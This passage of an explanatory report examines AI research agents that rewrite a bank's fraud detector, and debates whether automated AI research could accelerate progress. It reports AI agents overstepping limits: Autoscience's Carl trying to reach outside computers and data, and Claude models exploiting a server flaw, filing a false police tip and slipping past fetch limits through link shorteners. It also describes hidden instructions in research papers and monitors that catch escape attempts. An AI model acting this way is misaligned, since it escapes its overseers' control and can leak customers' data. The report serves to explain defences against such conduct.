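| Experiment tracker | Records the settings and score of every run | Add its own runs and read earlier ones | The agent deletes failed runs, so nobody knows how many candidates it tried |
| Computing cluster | Runs the training jobs | Start jobs up to a fixed limit | The agent runs up a large bill or delays other teams' work |
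| Model registry | Stores finished models and marks which one is live | Add candidates | The agent makes an unchecked model live |

The limit on computing matters because so many agents run at once. If 100 agents each use eight GPUs, at $2 an hour per GPU, they cost $38,400 a day.

A bank also has to know where an agent's language model runs, because it is often on another company's computers. If the agent prints ten payment records to see what the data look like, that company receives them too. The bank can avoid this by running the language model on its own machines, or reduce the harm by replacing names and card numbers with codes.

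Reading research papers adds another risk, because anyone can post a paper online and an attacker could hide instructions in one, such as an order to send training data to a web address. Language models sometimes follow such instructions. It would be safer to have one agent read papers without access to the training data, and pass a description of each method to a second agent that can see the data but can't reach the internet.

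The registry is the most sensitive of the five systems. If agents can release their own models, a mistake in any of the other four can reach the bank's customers before a person sees it. The bank could let agents add candidate models and have an employee approve each release, but that would limit how much Autoscience's "automated engineers" can deploy by themselves. Autoscience doesn't appear to have said which arrangement its customers use.

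### When agents work around restrictions

Autoscience blocked Carl's attempts to connect to cloud computers and collect its own data. Cowan told Buntz in April 2025 that such attempts were "a very common thing" among the company's models.

Carl may only have been trying to do its task, since a researcher short of data or computing power would also look for more. In a bank, though, the same attempt could copy customers' payment records to a computer the bank doesn't control. Autoscience sensibly made the action impossible, which is safer than telling an agent to avoid it.

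Events at Anthropic show why instructions aren't enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers:

- They used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- They submitted sensitive forms that they should not have submitted.
- They got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
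- They used link-shortening services to get past limits on their tool for fetching web pages.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip about seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip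 on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. A bank's agents would have plenty of opportunities to do the same. An agent that has used up its share of the cluster might start jobs under another team's account, and one that can't open a table of payments might use a password it found in the code repository. As in the link-shortening cases, an agent may also get around a list of approved websites by finding an approved site that forwards it to a forbidden one.

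Anthropic says the impact was minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so a bank can't use the report to estimate how often its own agents would do such things. It can still learn from how slowly the cases came to light, since most surfaced in a review of old transcripts that began in July.

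Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these attempts. For a bank, blocking an action before it runs is much better than reading logs afterwards, because nobody can take back payment data an agent has already sent.

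*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, relays Anthropic's view that more precise instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some failures. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and monitoring.

### From a good test score to live use

Suppose the agents have stayed within their permissions, and the new fraud detector catches 1,240 of the 2,000 frauds in the test set, compared with 1,200 for the old one. The bank would usually start by having both detectors score every live payment, while letting only the old one raise an alert or block a card.

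Silent running can reveal faults that no test on stored data would find. The new detector may be too slow, or it may need data that reaches the live system late, such as how many payments the same phone has made in the past minute. That number is easy to calculate from last year's records but may be out of date during a live payment.

If the silent run goes well, the bank starts a limited live trial. The new detector takes over for a random group of customers, say 5%, and can now block their payments. It's better to assign detectors by customer than by payment, because otherwise a criminal who tries a stolen card several times would face both detectors and need to fool only one.

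A limited trial is good at exposing crashes, slow answers and a sudden rise in blocked cards, but it takes a long time to confirm a small improvement. The table shows how long a bank with 100 million payments a year would need for an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of 2 percentage points. It assumes the bank accepts a 5% risk of approving a detector that is no better. The last column assumes that 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, because real card fraud is usually much rarer than the 2% in the running example.

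| Comparison | Frauds needed | Time if 2% of payments are frauds | Time if 0.1% are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running, where both detectors score every payment | 1,900 | 8 hours | 1 week |
| Live trial with 5% of customers | 77,000 | 2 weeks | 9 months |

The live trial takes longer because the two detectors are tested on different frauds and only one fraud in 20 reaches the new detector. If frauds come in batches, both comparisons take even longer. The bank should therefore use the silent run to measure the gain, and the live trial mainly to check that the new detector does no harm.

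After full release, the bank monitors the detector's speed, the share of payments it blocks, complaints and confirmed frauds. It also needs a way to return to the old detector, known as rollback. The registry keeps the old version for this purpose, and somebody has to keep supplying that version with the data it needs. It's best to agree beforehand on what triggers a rollback, such as a 20% rise in blocked payments, so nobody argues about it during an emergency. Rollback restores the old detector within minutes, but it can't help a customer who has already abandoned a purchase.

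### Why fraud is slow to measure

The times in the table leave out the wait for labels. When a detector misses a fraud, the bank usually finds out only when the customer reports the payment, which can take weeks. During a silent run, this delay makes the new detector look worse than it is.

Suppose there are 2,000 frauds. Both detectors flag 1,100 of them, the old one alone flags another 100, and the new one alone flags another 140. Staff check the old detector's alerts straight away, so they soon confirm all 1,200 frauds it flagged. Nobody acts on the new detector's alerts, so the 140 frauds that only it flagged go through, and the bank learns about them as customers report them.

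| Share of missed frauds that customers have reported | Old detector's confirmed catches | New detector's confirmed catches |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,200 | 1,135 |
| 50% | 1,200 | 1,170 |
| 75% | 1,200 | 1,205 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 1,240 |

The better detector looks worse until customers have reported about 71% of the missed frauds. An agent that reads these results too early would discard a real improvement. The bank can shorten the wait by having staff check some of the payments that only the new detector flagged.

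Once the new detector goes live, the error reverses. Staff immediately confirm the 1,240 frauds it caught, but at first customers have reported only a quarter of the 760 it missed, or 190. The detector therefore seems to have caught 1,240 of 1,430 frauds, or 87%, when it actually caught 1,240 of 2,000, or 62%. To avoid this mistake, the bank has to wait for the labels or compare payments of the same age.

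Criminals also change their methods once a detector starts blocking them. Stored data contain only the tricks they tried against earlier detectors, and a trial with 5% of customers gives them little reason to invent new ones. Part of the gain may therefore disappear after full release. The bank can keep the old detector running silently to help find the cause. If both detectors get worse at the same time, fraud has probably changed more broadly. If only the new one gets worse, criminals may have found a weakness specific to it.

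### What US regulators expect

American bank regulators publish guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because of a model. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

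The regulators expect a bank to match its checks to the model's importance. Before first use, a model generally goes through validation, a review of whether it works as expected and where its limits are. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely, and a limited live trial does both. The regulators also mention "out-of-time" testing, which for a fraud detector could mean training it on payments up to June and testing it on later ones. A random split can put frauds by the same gang in both the training and test data and make the detector look better than it is.

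The bank is still responsible for a model that comes from a supplier. The bank or an outside party should validate the model, even if the supplier keeps its code secret. The bank should also document and justify any changes made to suit its business, and Autoscience's whole service consists of such changes.

The guidance isn't binding. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or broken laws.

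The guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as an ordinary fraud detector. It excludes generative and agentic AI, including Autoscience's agents, because these technologies are new and changing quickly. The bank therefore has to decide for itself how to control the agents that rewrote its detector. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), published the same day, that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

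### How EU law separates fraud from credit

The EU's binding rules are stricter for credit scoring than for fraud detection. Annex III of the AI Act classifies systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Lawmakers explain in a recital that credit scores affect access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and that scoring systems may repeat old patterns of discrimination. A fraud detector can discriminate too, for example by blocking more honest payments from poorer districts, but a blocked payment usually does less lasting damage than a refused mortgage.

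Whether a system is high-risk depends on its main purpose. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq of draft guidelines from the European Commission, a system intended mainly to detect fraud isn't high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify. Anti-money-laundering systems normally aren't either, unless the bank also intends to use them to judge credit. The law firm William Fry notes that life and health insurers get no such exception when they assess risks and set prices.

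The duties for these high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance and human oversight, don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The checks that the Act requires of companies using such systems begin on the same day, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

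A bank might well use the same agents to improve both its fraud detector and its credit model. If an agent learned that customers' postcodes help detect fraud, it could then add postcodes to the credit model, where they may act as a proxy for ethnic origin. The bank would have to keep the two projects separate or review whatever passes between them.

### Who validates a model that keeps changing?

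The US regulators want "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. Autoscience can't provide all of this for its own work, because customers pay it to deliver improvements. A second group of its agents would have the same conflict of interest and would probably miss many of the same problems. The bank's own validation team or another outside firm would be a better reviewer, and either could use AI tools.

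The agents' speed is the harder problem. If a validation team needs two weeks to check each version, it can check 26 a year, while agents that deliver a new version every week produce 52. Customers' reports take even longer to arrive. If the bank needs eight weeks to learn how a version performed, about eight more will have gone live by then, and any of them could have caused a rise in fraud.

Since the regulators accept that validation should depend on how often and how much a model changes, a bank could sort changes by risk. If an agent only adjusts a setting within a range the team has already approved, a fixed set of automatic tests may be enough. A new source of data or a new kind of model would get a full review. The bank should also compare each version with the last one that people fully reviewed, because 20 small changes can add up to a large one.

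The bank could also let the agents experiment all the time but release only the best version each quarter. This would give the validators time to do their work and customers time to report fraud, but the bank would lose a few weeks of benefit from each improvement.

### What does slow adoption cost?

Cowan estimates that taking a year to adopt new research costs six or seven figures, but he gave R&D World no data for the estimate. The article illustrates the benefits of speed with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. OpenAI and others that used it early got years ahead of their competitors, but hardly any paper is worth as much.

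The fraud example gives a more ordinary figure. If the new detector catches 2 percentage points more of all frauds, and each extra catch saves $200, a year's delay costs the following:

| Payments a year | If 2% are frauds | If 0.1% are frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| 100 million | $8 million | $400,000 |

Cowan's range is therefore plausible for a large bank but far too high for a small one. It also applies only if the research helps, and most of it won't.

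Even a large bank could save only part of that amount by hiring Autoscience. Suppose the bank takes a year to adopt a method and spends six months of it finding the paper, writing the code and testing on stored data. If agents did that work in a week, the bank would get the improvement almost six months sooner. At the lower fraud rate, this would be worth a little under $200,000, before Autoscience's fee. The bank would still need the other six months for validation, silent running and waiting for labels.

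Cutting those six months too could easily cost the bank more than it saves. If a faulty release caught a share of frauds 10 percentage points lower than the old detector did, and the bank took eight weeks to notice, it would need 40 weeks of the 2-point improvement to make up the loss.

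## Would agents like these speed up AI progress?

Autoscience said in its March announcement that the main bottleneck for many machine-learning teams is now "the human capacity to create and test new ideas at scale", rather than computing power or data. If that's right, AI systems that can create and test ideas could speed up progress across the whole field as well as on one customer's model. Cowan says he aims to fit ten years of research into months.

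Cowan also wants the system to work on itself. Recursive self-improvement has been a goal since the company began, according to R&D World, and he hopes to build "AI models that are specialized in creating other AI models". He said the company's tool was already useful for training its own models, but using it to improve its own training process was still a plan.

The main objection is that an idea is of little use until somebody tests it. Tests take computing power and time, so an agent that thinks faster still has to wait for the results.

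### If thinking and coding become 100 times faster

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days. People spend 50 of them thinking and writing code, and experiments run for the other 50. If agents do the human part 100 times faster, it takes half a day, but the experiments still take 50 days. The cycle now lasts 50.5 days, so research is about twice as fast. In general:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

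Here p is the share of the cycle that people's work takes up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes.

| Share of the cycle that is people's work | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

Fitting ten years of progress into six months requires a 20-fold speed-up. If experiments take up more than 5% of the research cycle, faster thinking and coding alone can't achieve that.

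The share of a project's time taken up by people's work varies a lot between models. Suppose a researcher needs 40 hours to read a paper and adapt its method, then does ten training runs, one after another. For the bank's fraud detector, which trains in an hour, people's work takes 80% of the total time, and agents that do it 100 times faster make the project 4.8 times as fast. For the larger model that trains for two days, the runs take 480 hours, and the same agents save only about 8% of the time. Autoscience's claim about the bottleneck is therefore more plausible for the small, specialised models that many of its customers probably have than for the large models that matter most to AI progress.

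The calculation assumes that agents run the same experiments as people would, but a researcher with good judgement needs fewer. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best experts with 2.3 times less computing. If agents could do that across the whole field, the 50 days of experiments would shrink to about 22, and research would be 4.5 times as fast instead of twice as fast. To make research 20 times as fast, they would have to run only about an eleventh of the experiments.

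Better judgement can't remove every experiment, because developers still have to train the final model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the largest training runs take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this wait by training a finished model further, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

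### When can researchers replace computing power?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A taxi firm with 100 cars gains little from hiring a thousandth driver, so cars and drivers are complements. Research labour and computing power are substitutes if more thought can reduce the amount of experimentation needed, for example by designing experiments better or learning more from small ones.

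The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that keeps its costs down will use σ% more computing per researcher. Values above 1 mean substitutes, and values below 1 mean complements. A standard formula combines the two inputs:

research effort = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C and L are computing power and labour as multiples of today's levels, so both start at 1. The equal weights of ½ are an assumption. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(C × L). The table shows what happens if agents supply 100 times as much labour but computing power stays the same.

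| σ | Relationship | Research effort compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 |
| 0.5 | Complements | 2 |
| 0.89 | Weak complements | 7 |
| 1 | Borderline | 10 |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 35 |

The research cycle split evenly between people and experiments corresponds to a σ of 0.5. If σ is below 1, extra labour can speed up research only up to a limit, but that limit can be high. It is a factor of 2 when σ is 0.5 and roughly 300 when σ is 0.89.

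In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their costs. Companies behave this way when computing and researchers are substitutes, and the paper's estimate of σ was 2.58.

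But the largest models also grew enormously, so an experiment at close to full size became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, even a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

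The study gives two standard errors for each estimate. Using the larger one, the 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and from below zero to about 0.7 for the second. These intervals don't overlap, so the disagreement comes more from the choice of model than from chance. The first estimate also depends on how one calculates the price of computing, since one alternative method lowered it to 0.89.

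The data are also thin, with only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs.

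Later work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of when AI can replace human research labour, leaves limits on computing power for experiments to future research. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over from a small model to a larger one, which suggests that experiments can stay small, but the new optimisers' advantage shrank on larger models, so some experiments may need to grow.

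An AI company could find out by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Better fraud detectors don't improve the agents

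Recursive self-improvement requires the agents to improve the language models they run on, or the methods for training those models, so that the next generation of agents does better research. An agent that improves a bank's fraud detector doesn't become a better researcher, because the detector scores payments and can't read papers or write code.

Suppose the agents need 30 days to find each improvement. Ten improvements to the fraud detector take 300 days, because improving the detector doesn't make the agents faster. If each improvement instead makes the agents 10% faster, ten take 203 days. If each improvement is also 10% harder to find than the last, ten take 300 days again. The gain also shrinks if experiments take 15 of the 30 days and never speed up. Ten improvements then take 251 days, even if they don't get harder to find.

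Autoscience's commercial work could improve its agents indirectly. Customers' fees can pay for more computing, and a training method that works on one kind of model sometimes works on another. The effect would be more direct if the agents found better ways to train the company's own reasoning models. But even with nothing spent on salaries, $14 million would rent only about 800 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each.

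### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Most technologies contribute a little to their own improvement. Better computer chips, for example, help engineers design the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for a stronger effect, a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems keep speeding up progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power used for training stop growing.

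They measure AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, halving the computing needed to train a model to the same level is worth about 4.5 points. They read the historical data as showing, roughly, that research effort has had to double each time training efficiency doubled just to keep progress steady. For progress to accelerate by itself, each 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

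To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the older model didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points increase productivity by about half, well short of doubling it.

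Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the benefit of each point has been rising, so the average since early 2025 may understate the current rate. A gain in people's productivity raises total research output by a smaller proportion, because people are only one input.

The threshold is uncertain too. The 15% figure assumes that research effort and efficiency grow at the same rate, which gives a "return to research" of 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Those values lower the threshold to between 8% and 13% per point, and at the low end a gain of 9% would be enough. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months if AI did all the research, the return stayed that high and nothing else held the work back. The last condition assumes that computing power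 would not be a limit.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

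The central estimate, from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

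This counts against the view that limited computing power already prevents AI from speeding up research. But the assessment doesn't show how much faster Anthropic would have become with a fixed supply of chips, which is the case the table of elasticities describes. Other figures from inside Anthropic also suggest rapid change. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August.

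Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. He notes that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

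The difference matters because Anthropic uses early-warning thresholds to judge the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### A forecast that moved by years

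The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", changed its predictions within days of METR's assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing to AI 80% of the 0.9 in extra speed that METR estimated gives roughly the same result (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The same calculation with METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives 1.3.

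If people's work takes up half of the research cycle and experiments take as long as before, that work has to become almost six times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts hadn't changed much. At the time, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

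They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the trend in self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in productivity gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
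| The group's full model, given a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment, so an error there would shift those dates in the same direction. The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed a test. In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was below 4% even in the model's most aggressive version. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They say they published quickly and may have made mistakes, but doubt any would overturn the main result.

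Lorica's main reservation about METR's evidence is that much of it concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. The same reservation applies to the forecast. Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had described how AI progress could accelerate on tasks that are easy to check, such as making training more efficient, without being as fast on most of the work people do. A Superhuman AI Researcher could then arrive well before AI that outperforms experts at almost everything.

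### Slowing the loop on purpose

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI companies should slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The laws would also control the pace of frontier development, with a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding.

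The speed limit could be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

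In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these measures would slow AI progress. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods assume that companies keep observing the waiting periods as AI research becomes automated, for years if necessary.

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
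|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, a six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can use the six weeks to find better methods for when training starts. A waiting period, by contrast, keeps each new model out of the research that produces the next one, so the lost time accumulates over the generations.

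Amodei can still be right that six weeks is a lot, because he is comparing it with the gap between competitors. A company can lose its lead in six weeks even if the industry barely slows down. Lifland considers the measures a step in the right direction but wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

The waiting period Amodei describes would hardly affect Autoscience's current business. It would restrict the use of new frontier models to build later frontier models, which don't include products like a bank's fraud detector. Autoscience could use a new model for customers as soon as it went on sale, even if the company that built it still had to wait before using it for its own frontier research.
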